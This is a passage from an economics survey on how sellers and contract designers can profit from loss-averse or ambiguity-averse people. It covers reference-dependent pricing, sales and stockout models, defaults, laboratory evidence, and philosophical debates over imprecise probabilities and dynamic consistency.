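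*Knightian Uncertainty and Moral Hazard* (Giuseppe Lopomo, Luca Rigotti and Chris Shannon, 2011) studies a worker with Bewley preferences. The employer's incentives have to work under every prior in the worker's set. Under certain conditions there is a single best contract, which pays a flat wage plus a fixed bonus for some results. The terms are clear and the imprecision lies in the worker's beliefs, so this result explains why contracts may be simple but does not describe a way to exploit him.

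### Loss aversion around expectations

Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. To apply it, an economist has to know what a person compares the outcome with. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that this reference point is what the person recently expected. If it were the status quo instead, someone who missed a concert would feel the same whether or not he had expected to attend. Expectations also explain why shopkeepers do not feel a loss when they sell their stock, since they expected to sell it.

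Take a buyer who values a pair of shoes at v and can buy them at price p. If he expected to end up with shoes worth v_r to him (zero if he expected none) and to pay p_r, his utility from buying is

v − p + μ(v − v_r) + μ(p_r − p)

where μ(x) = ηx for gains and μ(x) = ηλx for losses. The weight η measures how much gains and losses matter to him, and λ, which is above 1, measures his loss aversion. He assesses shoes and money separately, so giving up the shoes can feel like a loss even when he keeps the cash.

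Let v = 100, η = 1 and λ = 3. If the buyer did not expect to buy, the shoes are worth 200 to him, including the pleasure of the gain, and each dollar he spends counts as a loss of 4, so he buys at any price up to 50. If he was certain that he would buy at the asking price, going without the shoes hurts him three times as much as they are worth, and he buys at any price up to 200. At prices between 50 and 200, he therefore buys if he was certain he would and doesn't buy if he did not expect to.

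Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the buyer expects only what he would actually do, and that he picks the plan he likes best among those he would carry out. If there is a single price and he knows it in advance, he buys when it is at most 100, as he would without loss aversion, so the seller gains nothing.

She can gain if he is misled. Kőszegi and Rabin mention car dealers who promise a very low price and raise it once the customer has got used to the idea of owning the car. With the same preferences, a buyer who values a car at 10,000 dollars and is sure of getting it for 8,000 will still buy if the price rises to 14,000. If the dealer had promised 4,000, the buyer would compare the new price with that promise and refuse anything above 12,000, so a promise that is too good works less well.

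### Rare sales and a high regular price

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2014), in *Regular prices and sales*, showed that a monopolist can exploit the same attachment without deceiving anyone. She announces the probability of each price and keeps to those probabilities. The buyer forms his expectations, sees the price drawn, and decides whether to buy.

In an example with two prices, the shoes cost 50 a quarter of the time and 133.33 otherwise. These numbers are not from the paper but follow from its assumptions. The buyer again values the shoes at 100, with η = 1 and λ = 3. The table gives his expected utility from each plan if he carries it out.

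| Plan | Value of the shoes minus price | Gains and losses against expectations | Total | Would he carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Buy only in the sale | 12.50 | −56.25 | −43.75 | Yes |
| Always buy | −12.50 | −31.25 | −43.75 | Yes |

Never buying would be best, but he cannot rely on himself to stick to that. If he expected to go without and then found the shoes at 50, he would be just willing to buy, and by assumption he does. So he has to expect to own the shoes at least a quarter of the time.

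If the buyer buys only in the sale, he is often disappointed. The two outcomes differ by 150 (100 in shoes and 50 in money), and since losses count 3 and gains 1, his expected net loss is 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 150 = 56.25. If he buys every time, he is sure to get the shoes, and only the price varies, by 83.33. He is therefore willing to pay the regular price, and the seller earns 112.50 on average for shoes the buyer values at 100.

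The buyer does worse than someone who could not buy at all. In the shop he treats his expectations as fixed and ignores that his willingness to buy in a sale raised them. The bidders in Bose and Daripa's descending auction have a similar weakness, since they too cannot stick to the plan they preferred at the start.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's best scheme uses many sale prices, each of them rare. The lowest is 50, which makes it impossible for the buyer to plan on never buying. Once he expects to buy at 50, he is slightly attached to the shoes, so he cannot resist a slightly higher price either, and the same reasoning repeats up to a price of about 81. The regular price is about 1.5 times the value of the shoes. The seller keeps it fixed because varying it would expose the buyer to further losses and lower what he is willing to pay.

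The scheme works only if the seller can commit to it. Once the buyer has formed his expectations, she would rather charge the high price every time than offer the sale price, and a buyer who foresaw that would not become attached. Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest that a shop's reputation can substitute for a formal commitment. The scheme also requires market power. If two shops announce their prices before the buyer chooses where to go, he avoids the one that would manipulate him, and both end up charging a fixed price equal to cost. If checking the price takes enough effort, the buyer can stay away, and a fixed price is again best for the seller.

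The harm to the buyer is extreme in this model partly because the seller knows exactly how much he values the shoes. A buyer who values them at far more than any price she charges is still better off buying them.

### Bargains in short supply

A shop can create the same uncertainty with a bargain that may run out. Rosato (2016), in *Selling Substitute Goods to Loss-Averse Consumers*, considered a shop selling two similar products to customers who each want only one. In his example, scaled to dollars and with the same η and λ, customers value the better product at $120 and the other at $80, and the products cost the shop $72 and $40.

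If customers were not loss averse, the shop would sell everyone the better product at 120 and earn 48 per customer. With loss-averse customers, it earns more by pricing the better product at 60, stocking enough for a quarter of them, and charging 120 for the inferior one. Customers plan to buy the better product if they can and the inferior one otherwise, because going home with nothing would be too painful. The shop loses 12 on each better product and gains 80 on each inferior one, so it earns 57 per customer on average.

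Customers pay 15 more on average than the goods are worth to them, even before counting their disappointment. Total surplus is also lower, at 42 instead of the 48 it would be if everyone bought the better product. The shop still comes out ahead because the 15 that customers overpay is more than the 6 of lost surplus.

Here the bargain is the better product, and the shop sells it below cost. The more the customer values the bargain, the more he will pay for the substitute to avoid leaving empty-handed. Stocking more bargains strengthens his attachment and supports a higher price for the substitute, but the shop then sells fewer substitutes. Rosato finds that the shop always stocks more of the substitute than of the bargain.

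In Rosato's model, the shop tells customers how many bargains it has. This disclosure does not protect them. They know the odds of getting a bargain, but they would be better off if they could commit to staying at home. US guidance on bait advertising requires a shop to stock enough of an advertised product to meet expected demand unless it clearly discloses that supply is limited. Rosato warns that this exception may leave consumers worse off.

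### Evidence from shops

Supermarket prices roughly follow the pattern that Heidhues and Kőszegi describe. The studies they cite found that regular prices change about once a year, while temporary price changes are mostly cuts and average 22% below the regular price. Heidhues and Kőszegi acknowledge that they know of no compelling evidence for their explanation over others, such as that a shop may hold sales to reach customers who would never pay the full price. One difference they point to is that their seller earns more when the price is high, whereas in models where sales attract low-paying customers, a sale has to bring in enough profit to make up for lost future sales.

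How shoppers respond to stock shortages is also consistent with Rosato's account. He cites studies in which between 30% and 80% of shoppers bought a substitute in the same shop when a product had run out. In another study he cites, shoppers were more willing to do this if the missing product had been on sale or the shop had announced limited supplies. These studies don't show that the shops planned the shortages or that the substitutes were bad value.

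Better evidence comes from settings where only expectations change. Heidhues and Kőszegi report an experiment by Keith Ericson and Andreas Fuster in which people who expected an 80% to 90% chance of getting an object were willing to pay 20% to 30% more for it than people who expected a 10% to 20% chance. Another researcher ran a similar experiment and did not find the effect. Shum (2015) used data from an online hardware retailer to test how the end of a discount on one product affects sales of a substitute, which buyers are less likely to have stockpiled. The results were consistent with loss aversion, and the bias was stronger among less experienced customers.

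### Do defaults exploit people or help them?

*Status quo bias in decision making* found that people in a series of experiments stuck with the status quo disproportionately often, as did faculty members choosing real health plans and retirement programmes. The best-known figures come from Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's 2001 study of a large US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan unless they opted out. Participation was 86% among employees hired after the change, against 49% among those hired in the year before it. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a substantial average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies.

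These results show that defaults can change what many people do, but not whether the change helped them. Automatic enrolment probably benefits employees who meant to save and never got round to it. But in the company Madrian and Shea studied, many of those enrolled also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay and the default fund, a cautious money market fund, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination. Some may have saved less, or in a worse fund, than if they had chosen for themselves. If the default fund had charged high fees, the same reluctance to switch would have kept them in it.

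To show that a default exploits people, a study would have to establish more than how many stay enrolled. It would also have to establish what people choose when they must decide for themselves, whether they are worse off under the default, and whether whoever set it profits from the difference.

The figures also do not show why people stay. Some may read the default as advice, and others may put off the paperwork or never look at the alternatives. The ticket example suggests how to separate Bewley's explanation from these. If people keep the ticket because they cannot rank the options, they should ask for the refund once they learn the exact odds and see that the ticket is overpriced. Paperwork, inattention or loss aversion could keep people in a default even after they had such information.

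## Do people in experiments behave as the theory assumes?

The designers in the earlier sections profit from agents who dislike unknown odds, and some also need agents who abandon a plan when news arrives. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people's dislike of unknown odds, but only a few on whether they abandon plans. Hardly any of these experiments include a designer who could profit from either behaviour.

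### How common is ambiguity aversion?

How many people appear averse to ambiguity depends on how the experiment measures it. Kellner and colleagues compared the sure sums people would accept in place of a bet on an urn with known odds and a bet on an urn with unknown odds. Of their 119 subjects, 54% were averse to ambiguity, 28% were neutral and 18% liked it. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, set up the bets so that avoiding the unknown odds lowered a student's expected winnings by about 5 cents. Only 32% of their 157 students were averse, 42% were neutral, 8% liked ambiguity and the rest were mixed. Charness, Karni and Levin (2013), in *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions*, let people choose which events to bet on, which gave them less reason to suspect a rigged urn. A large majority were neutral and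 few were averse.

Economists can also measure attitudes to ambiguity outside the laboratory. They find the known chance of winning that a person values as much as a bet on some event, such as a 4% rise in the stock market within a month, and then do the same for a bet against the event. The two chances add up to 1 for an ambiguity-neutral person and to less for an averse one, just as the maxmin agent's values for the two bets on urn B added up to 60 dollars instead of 100. By this measure, about 60% of some 300 Dutch investors were averse in 2018, and the rest were neutral or liked ambiguity. People who were averse towards one investment tended to be averse towards the others, but the same person could find the odds much less clear for one asset than for another. The odds seemed clearer when the company was familiar or the investor knew more about finance. A designer should therefore expect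 to gain more from ambiguity when her customers are new to her trade.

Most of the investors also treated uncertain events too much like even bets, which makes unlikely wins look better than they are. People often prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, but they typically avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann warn that many theoretical applications involve rare events and losses, while most of the evidence comes from the basic Ellsberg choice.

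People often like to bet on unlikely gains at unknown odds, which could be a problem for contracts with many versions. Suppose the client who wanted the mixed job could observe ten kinds of success and sealed one of ten versions, each paying for only one kind. A worker who took the easy job for one kind of success would be betting that the sealed version paid for it. He might like that bet, in which case the versions meant to deter him from the easy job would attract him to it.

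### How strong is it?

Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, report that people in earlier experiments were willing to give up roughly 10% to 20% to avoid ambiguity. They also cite a study in which people still preferred to avoid ambiguity after Ellsberg's paradox was explained to them.

We can compare these figures with the ranges of probabilities that the earlier schemes require. A maxmin agent who gives up 10% to 20% values a 100-dollar bet on urn B at 40 to 45 dollars, so he acts as if the lowest probability of either colour were between 0.40 and 0.45. The table shows what happens in the two-version examples if the agent is at the more cautious end, with a range of 0.4 to 0.6.

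| Scheme | Range it needs as first described | Result with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract for two districts | 1/3 to 2/3 | Client keeps 1.17, against 1 with a clear contract and 1.25 at best |
| Contract for the mixed job | 1/6 to 5/6 | Each version must pay 20 instead of 6 |
| Two hidden selling rules | Wider than 0.2 to 0.8 to beat a posted price | Posted price earns more |
| Coloured lights about the other player | 1/3 to 2/3 | Player lies |
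| Drug test that the physician cannot read | 1/4 to 3/4 | Physician prescribes the generic |
| Opposite side bets between bidders | 0 to 1 | Works with bets five times as large |

Most of the schemes fail or become much more expensive with an agent of typical caution. The comparison is rough, because some people are far more cautious than average, and a contract drafted by someone with an interest in the outcome may worry people more than a draw from an urn does.

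The maxmin rule does not describe people's behavior very well. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that empirical tests give it little support, and Kellner and colleagues cite an experiment whose results fit the smooth model better. Designers generally earn less from agents with smooth preferences, as the seller did in the earlier example.

Other evidence favours the designer. In theory, a worker can escape an ambiguous contract by tossing a coin between two shortcuts. But Bleichrodt and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler in which people rated a coin toss between two complementary ambiguous bets below either bet alone, even though the toss removes the ambiguity. Workers with these preferences would not toss a coin to escape the contract.

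### Do people abandon their plans when news arrives?

Several schemes, including the seller's secret offers, the coloured lights and the unreadable drug test, depend on people changing their minds. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested whether people change their minds in this way.

The experimenters used a bag of 200 cards, each with a colour and a number. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had the same mix. A fellow student had set the proportions without knowing how they would affect anyone's winnings.

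1. Each student chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of 10 euros.
2. The fellow student drew a card and announced whether it was odd or even.
3. Each student chose a colour again.

In the first step, a student can hedge by choosing blue for odd and yellow for even. This wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the unknown proportions, while choosing red for both wins on 66. If the card is then announced to be odd, the hedge no longer works, because blue wins on anything from 1 to 67 of the 100 remaining cards and red wins on 33. An ambiguity-averse student who is dynamically consistent sticks to blue, but one who considers only what can still happen, a principle called consequentialism, switches to red.

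Of the 51 ambiguity-averse students, 22 hedged in the first step. After the announcement, 17 of these 22 switched to red and 4 kept to their plan. Only 10% of the ambiguity-neutral students who had hedged switched to red. In an earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, subjects only imagined the news. Only 14.5% of the averse subjects in that experiment kept to their plans, compared with 17.6% in the new experiment on a comparable count.

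When ambiguity-averse people have a plan that news could lead them to reverse, most of them behave as the theory of ambiguous messages assumes. But few students were in that position. Many ambiguity-averse students chose red for both odd and even at the start, giving up the slightly better hedge, so they had no hedge to abandon. Of all 157 students, 26 (17%) switched from a hedge to red. A designer who sent ambiguous messages to an unselected group might change the choices of only a small part of it.

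The students lost only about 5 cents on average by switching, so the experiment cannot show whether they would do the same for large sums. They also did not know they would choose twice, whereas the bidders in Bose and Daripa's auction foresee that they will change their minds and take part anyway. Real people who foresaw this might instead bind themselves to a plan or stay away, and the experiment gave the students no chance to do either.

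### How do people react to ambiguous messages?

Kellner and colleagues tested the listener's side of their theory of ambiguous talk. A computer drew a number from 0 to 100, and the subject earned more for a closer guess. If the number was below 50, the computer showed a star. Otherwise it showed one of two other symbols, one for numbers from 50 up to a known cutoff and one for numbers above it. A ball drawn from an urn determined which symbol had which meaning.

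If the cutoff is 96, a Bayesian who finds both colours equally likely guesses 75 after either symbol. A maxmin agent gives extra weight to the small interval at the top and guesses 83.9. If the cutoff is 54, the small interval is at the bottom and he guesses 66.1. Maxmin agents should therefore guess closer to the cutoff than Bayesians do.

Guesses did move that way, but this may partly reflect anchoring, the tendency of some people to be drawn to any number they see. Kellner and colleagues measured anchoring in separate tasks where the cutoff carried no information and subtracted it. They focused on the 57 subjects who could work out the right answer when the message was clear. Among these, ambiguity-averse subjects facing an urn of unknown composition raised their guesses by about 1.3 points for every 10-point rise in the cutoff, while the maxmin rule predicts 3.5 to 4.2 points. Ambiguity-neutral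 subjects showed no significant effect.

The link to ambiguity is weaker than this suggests. When ambiguity-averse subjects knew that the urn held equal numbers of red and blue balls, their guesses still rose by about 1 point. That effect is not significantly different from zero, but the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish it from 1.3 either. The weaker half of the subjects also reacted to the cutoff, whatever their attitude to ambiguity. A speaker could influence such listeners with this kind of message, but not for the reason the theory gives.

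The speaker would still gain something from a weak reaction. In the budget example, ambiguous talk lowered the director's average loss from 308 to 258. If he shifted his budgets by only a third as much, his loss would fall to about 281, which is roughly half the improvement.

People may also react selectively to ambiguous messages. Kellner and colleagues describe an experiment by Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva, who asked people to price an even bet with and without a message that could only make its odds less clear. A maxmin agent who updates prior by prior should pay less after such a message, but the subjects did not. Christopher Kops and Illia Pasichnichenko, by contrast, reported that their subjects preferred not to see an ambiguous message, and preferred a bet to which it was irrelevant even though the alternative paid slightly more.

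Kellner and colleagues suggest that people may ignore ambiguous messages that are useless to them and respond to those that are useful. If so, mutually beneficial talk would hold up better in practice than exploitation. The director would listen, because he learns from the head's words whether the need is low or high. The physician might ignore the unreadable test, since ignoring it would be better on average.

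The measured attitudes also determine who gains from unclear product information. *Benefits and Challenges of Ambiguous Product Information* (Lang and Wasser, 2026) studies this in theory, without an experiment. The buyer puts weight α on the worst case and the rest on the best case. In the paper's example, scaled to dollars, an object is worth $0 or $100 to her with equal chances. With one kind of clear information, she values it at $40 five times out of six and at $100 otherwise, so the seller charges $40 and she gains $10 on average. If the information is instead ambiguous, so that some results might mean the object is worthless, and α is 1/2, she values it at $20 after the most common result. As long as the seller thinks it fairly unlikely that those results mean the object is worthless, he does best to cut the price to $20, and she gains $30 on average.

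The seller in this model can gain from ambiguity only if the buyer gives some weight to the best case. He cannot gain from it with a pure maxmin buyer, the kind easiest to exploit with hidden pricing rules. The taste for ambiguity that many people show when gains are unlikely therefore matters as much to such a seller as their aversion to it.

### Bidders who know little about their rivals

Ambiguity-averse bidders who fear strong rivals should bid more in a first-price auction when they do not know how values are distributed. Jamison and Karlan report that the experiment by Chen, Katuščák and Ozdenoren found lower bids under ambiguity, which looks like a preference for ambiguity. But the experiment did not measure bidders' attitudes separately, and averse bidders with certain sets of priors can also bid less, as in the earlier example with the middling prior. The result therefore counts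 against the simple prediction but does not establish the bidders' attitude to ambiguity.

Overbidding in laboratory first-price auctions is not strong evidence for the theory either. Salo and Weber explained it by ambiguity aversion, but Jamison and Karlan note that people overbid even more in second-price auctions, where doubts about a rival should not affect bids.

Their own experiment at Berkeley examined what bidders want to know. Pairs of students competed in ten first-price auctions, with a new partner each time. Under one set of rules both bidders saw both values, and under the other each saw only his own and knew nothing about how the values arose. Seeing both values usually hurts bidders when the values are close, because the bidder with the higher value has to bid about as much as his rival's value. Bidders who saw both values earned 5.91 dollars on average, and those who saw only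 their own earned 8.04.

Before bidding, each student said which rules he preferred and how much he valued that preference, up to 10 dollars. The rules were then assigned at random. A student who got the rules he preferred paid the sum he had named, and one who did not received it. Jamison and Karlan write that about half chose open values, but their table shows that 72 of the 105 bidders did. The most ambiguity-averse students were about 38 percentage points more likely to choose open values than the least averse, and their stated preference for open values was about 4.11 dollars stronger.

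Many people were therefore willing to pay for information that lowered their earnings, and ambiguity-averse people were more willing than others. The experiment cannot show that aversion was the reason. Students who bid in round numbers also tended to prefer open values, so some may have wanted an easier problem, and they had no results from earlier rounds to show them that open values lowered their earnings. The lower earnings came from competition between informed bidders and would occur with ambiguity-neutral bidders too.

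The result suggests that a seller could profit from ambiguity-averse bidders in a different way, by charging them for clarity and then also benefiting from their higher bids. Nobody played the seller in this experiment, so it did not test whether sellers would think of this.

### Do designers profit from real people?

None of these experiments has a designer who chooses between clear and ambiguous terms and keeps what she earns. Kellner and colleagues used a computer as the speaker and list games between two people as future work. Dütting and colleagues' results on ambiguous contracts are theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested such contracts in the laboratory yet.

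In some experiments, people profit from vague language because their audience makes an error of reasoning, not because it dislikes unknown odds. In a 2011 study by Marta Serra-Garcia and colleagues, which Kellner and colleagues cite, a leader who knew the value of a shared project could send messages to the others. Leaders preferred vague messages to outright lies and did just as well with them, because followers inferred too little from the vagueness.

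Field evidence is thin and mixed. Secret reserve prices lowered revenue on eBay, while descending auctions earned more than first-price ones. *Ambiguity in digital advertising* studies tens of thousands of online display ads and finds that those with unclear images or text drew more clicks but led to fewer purchases, so an advertiser who pays by the click would pay more and sell less. "Ambiguous" here means hard to interpret, so the finding does not bear directly on unknown probabilities. But as in the eBay result, unclear terms also affect whether people want to deal at all, and most of the models leave that effect out.

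## Are ambiguity-averse agents easier to exploit than Bayesian ones?

Whether ambiguity aversion makes an agent easier to exploit depends on what counts as exploitation. At least four things might:

- The agent accepts deals that together leave him worse off whatever happens, which is a sure loss.
- He turns down deals that together would leave him better off whatever happens, which is a forgone sure gain.
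- The other party takes a larger share of the surplus than she could from someone else.
- The other party steers him to the choice she prefers.

Philosophers have argued mostly about sure losses and sure gains, while the designers in the earlier sections profit from larger shares and from steering.

### Sure losses

A Bayesian agent accepts a bet only if its expected payoff under his prior is non-negative. The total expected payoff of the bets he accepts is then also non-negative, so together they cannot lose money in every case. The same is true of a maxmin agent who takes on new bets one at a time, because each bet he accepts has a non-negative expected payoff under every prior in his set.

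He can still lose money when he sells. Suppose he owns both of the earlier bets on urn B, which he values at 30 dollars each although together they pay 100 for certain. If he judges each bet by itself, a dealer can buy first one and then the other for 31 each, leaving him with 62 dollars instead of 100. A Bayesian agent would never sell both for 62, because his two valuations add up to 100.

A maxmin agent who considers everything he owns when pricing a ticket also avoids the loss. Selling the red ticket would leave him with only the black one, which he values at 30, so he asks at least 70 for the red ticket and then at least 30 for the black one. The dealer profits only if the agent values each ticket separately.

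### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argued that a perfectly rational agent must have a single probability for every proposition. Let H be a proposition, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Someone offers an agent bet A and then immediately bet B. The agent knows in advance about both bets, learns nothing about H in between, and cares only about money. Suppose he assigns H the range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8.

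| Bets accepted | H is true | H is false | Expected payoff at 0.1 | Expected payoff at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A maxmin agent who judges each bet alone values A at −5 and B at −7.5, so he declines both and forgoes the sure gain of 5 from taking them together. A Bayesian agent accepts A if his probability for H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so he always accepts at least one. He may accept only one. At a probability of 0.9, for example, he declines A and accepts B, which he values at 12.5. Elga claims only that no rational agent would decline both.

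Declining both bets is a mistake, but nobody in Elga's story profits from it. The person offering the bets only avoids losing 5. Someone can profit from the agent's caution only if a third party can collect the gain he gives up, as the dealer did with the two tickets.

Elga considered several ways for the agent to keep his range of probabilities and still avoid the mistake. He could bet as if H had the probability at the middle of the range, 0.45. But then he would have to value a 100-dollar ticket on H at exactly 45 dollars, and anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin for an exact probability should be just as suspicious of an exact price. Alternatively, declining A could narrow his range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that he then accepts B. Elga objects that someone who puts on a rain poncho would then have to become confident of rain, although his choice of clothes is not evidence about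 the weather.

The remaining proposals leave the agent's beliefs unchanged. He could decline A while planning to accept B. Or he could regard declining both as irrational, even though each choice is rational by itself. Elga replied with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Once she has declined A, accepting or declining B has the same consequences for her as if she had never been offered A. Rationality should therefore require the same of her in both situations, but under these proposals it does not.

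Two years later, Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that the maxmin rule escapes his argument if the agent looks ahead. The agent can reason backwards:

1. If he has accepted A, declining B leaves him with A alone, which is worth −5 at worst, and accepting B guarantees him 5. He will accept.
2. If he has declined A, accepting B is worth −7.5 at worst. He will decline and end up with nothing.
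3. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and declining it leads to 0, so he accepts A, and then B.

This reply works only if the agent knows that B is coming and takes A into account when he judges B. A Bayesian agent would accept at least one of the bets even if neither condition held.

A Bewley agent who looks ahead but judges each bet separately declines both. Once he holds A, adding B isn't better under every prior, because B loses money on average if H is unlikely. He therefore expects to be left with A alone, which isn't better than nothing under every prior. He does better if he judges the bets as one plan. Accepting both is better than accepting neither under every prior, so he adopts that plan, and if it then becomes his status quo, as in Bewley's first version of inertia, he carries it out. Elga would object that this makes B's merits depend on a plan that Sally has no reason to care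 about. The objection is weaker when following the plan secures the money. A person who cares only about money then has a good reason to become someone who follows such plans, even if each step looks optional when he reaches it.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

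### What happens when news arrives between the choices

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) based their critique on agents who, unlike Elga's, learn something between bets. They argued that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd.

An earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives the examples. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in any proportion. A bet that pays $10 on black or yellow is worth $3.33 to a maxmin agent, since there may be no yellow balls. A bet that pays $10 on red or yellow is worth $6.67.

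Suppose the agent can have the bet on black or yellow for free. For a small fee, he can instead get 10 dollars if the ball is yellow and, if he is told it isn't, choose between betting on black and betting on red. He pays the fee because he plans to choose red, which would give him the bet on red or yellow, which he prefers. Once he learns that the ball isn't yellow, he updates prior by prior. Black now has a probability of at least 1/3, while red's might be zero, so he chooses black. He has therefore paid for the bet on black or yellow, which he could have had for free. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use a tiny fee, but this agent would pay up to 3.33 dollars.

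He loses because he does not foresee that he will change his mind. An agent who foresees it refuses to pay the fee, but he would pay up to 3.33 not to learn whether the ball is yellow before betting on red or yellow. An agent who binds himself to his plan, as Hanany and Klibanoff propose, has neither problem, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein find his behaviour odd too. Suppose a yellow ball pays nothing, but he can spend money beforehand to make it pay 10. If this costs 3, he spends it and later bets on red. If it costs 4, he saves the money and later bets on black. In both cases he knows when he bets that the ball is not yellow, so the two situations differ only in the money he has already spent.

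Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, agreed that naive choice is not rational but defended the rest. A theory can have any two of three things: full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and choices that ignore what can no longer happen. In his view, someone who prefers one pair to another expresses a taste, not a principle of rationality. He also argued that money already spent does not directly affect the later bet and only determines which plan was best at the start.

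Siniscalchi's main point is that the agent who avoids the news is making a trade-off, not showing a dislike of information itself. Hearing the news gives him more to act on but takes away his ability to commit. If he could commit to any plan, information would never hurt him, since he could always plan to ignore it. In a variant where the agent needs the news to win on both red and yellow, the news raises the value of his best plan from 3.33 to 6.67 if he can commit. Without commitment, he knows he will switch to black, so the news is worth nothing to him.

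Siniscalchi answers the charge that ambiguity-averse agents are irrational, but a designer could still profit from them. If the agent reasonably values commitment at 3.33 dollars, someone who controls the news can charge him that much to withhold it. A Bayesian agent would not pay to have news withheld, or for an option he will not use.

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, answers the critique differently. Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the reports an agent thinks he might receive, since those are the ones he plans for, and not to the reports a theorist has in mind. Hill's example is an investor in a drug company who later hears only that a trial did not go badly. If she had thought that the company might report nothing, her earlier preference was not a plan for this report, and changing her mind does not contradict it. Hill proves that, on this view,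 an agent turns down information only if it would compromise other information he expected to receive. This makes the agent's behaviour coherent, but a designer who picks the report can still choose one that the agent didn't plan for.

### Caution when the prior may be wrong

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also propose an explanation for Ellsberg's choices. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet often knows more about it or can change the odds, as with a used car or a horse race, so wariness is sensible. On their account, people mistakenly carry that wariness over to laboratory urns. Siniscalchi doubts that this can account for so many experiments in so many countries. But even if Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, their argument supports caution when dealing with a designer, who knows more or sets the odds.

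Caution helps most clearly when the prior is wrong. Suppose a ticket pays 100 dollars with a true probability of 0.3. A Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.5 pays up to 50 for it, and at that price he loses 20 on average. A maxmin agent who thinks the probability is between 0.3 and 0.7 pays at most 30 and loses nothing on average. But the same caution can make him miss a gain when the ticket is underpriced. If the true probability is 0.6 and the price is 35, the Bayesian agent buys and gains 25 on average, while the maxmin agent declines.

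| True probability | Offer | Bayesian agent, prior 0.5 | Maxmin agent, 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | To buy the ticket at 45 | Buys and loses 15 | Declines |
| 0.6 | To buy the ticket at 35 | Buys and gains 25 | Declines |
| 0.5 | To sell a ticket he owns for 35 | Keeps it | Sells and loses 15 |

As the last row shows, the maxmin rule protects buyers but not owners. An owner who fears his ticket is nearly worthless sells it too cheaply, and he would overpay for insurance for the same reason. The rule protects buyers only if the true probability is in the set. If it were 0.2, the maxmin agent would still pay up to 30 and could lose 10 on average.

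A Bayesian agent can be just as careful if he thinks about why the ticket is for sale. Suppose he finds every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely, which gives the ticket an expected value of 50. He also believes that the seller knows the true probability and sells only when the price is at least what the ticket is worth. If she offers it at 50, the probability must be between 0.3 and 0.5, so the ticket is worth only 40 on average. If she offers it at 40, it is worth only 35 on average. He expects to lose at any price above 30, so he pays at most 30, like the maxmin agent. But if the seller knows no more than he does, he will pay up to 50, while the maxmin agent still stops at 30. The Bayesian who lost 20 therefore lost it by ignoring the seller's motives, which an agent with a single prior need not do.

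The two kinds of agent thus risk losing their share of the surplus under different conditions. When the equal-payoff condition holds, a Bayesian worker or buyer who receives an ambiguous offer keeps what he would get from a clear one, but a maxmin worker or buyer may lose it. Without that condition, a client could profit from a Bayesian worker who is too optimistic about which version she sealed, but a maxmin worker would refuse any job that loses him money under the stingiest version.

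### Steering

Designers can steer both kinds of agent, as the prosecutor steered the Bayesian judge and the drug company steered the maxmin physician. The physician did worse by listening, but a Bayesian agent who foresees how the designer will behave never expects listening to leave them worse off.

That guarantee holds only under the agent's own prior. If only 15% of defendants are guilty but the judge believes that 30% are, he still convicts everyone the test incriminates. His verdicts are then correct about 64% of the time, compared with 85% if he acquitted everyone. A prosecutor who knew the true rate could therefore harm him even with an unambiguous test.

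A maxmin agent can be steered even when his beliefs about the state are accurate. A maxmin sender can gain from ambiguous evidence only if the agent abandons his plans, but an ambiguous contract can steer the agent even if he keeps to them.

### When ambiguity aversion enlarges the surplus

A designer who exploits an agent's caution may also create surplus that would be lost with a Bayesian agent. The standard example is bargaining between a seller and a buyer who each privately know what the object is worth to them. They should trade whenever the buyer values it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, if the possible values overlap, no mechanism can ensure this for Bayesian traders when both must be willing to take part and there is no outside money. Each has a reason to misstate their value to get a better price, so some good trades fail. If both values are spread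 evenly from 0 to 100, perfect trade would create an average surplus of 16.7. The best mechanism for Bayesian traders achieves 14.1, because they trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25.

In *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, Bose and Mutuswami (2012) show that a small amount of ambiguity nearly removes this loss. They adapt Bose and Daripa's auction with falling prices and give the buyer the same kind of ε-contaminated beliefs, here about the seller's value. At each price, a third party asks the seller whether she will sell and, if she agrees, asks the buyer whether he will buy. The seller agrees until the price falls below her value. Like the bidders in the auction, the buyer settles for a small gain because in his worst case the seller is about to withdraw.

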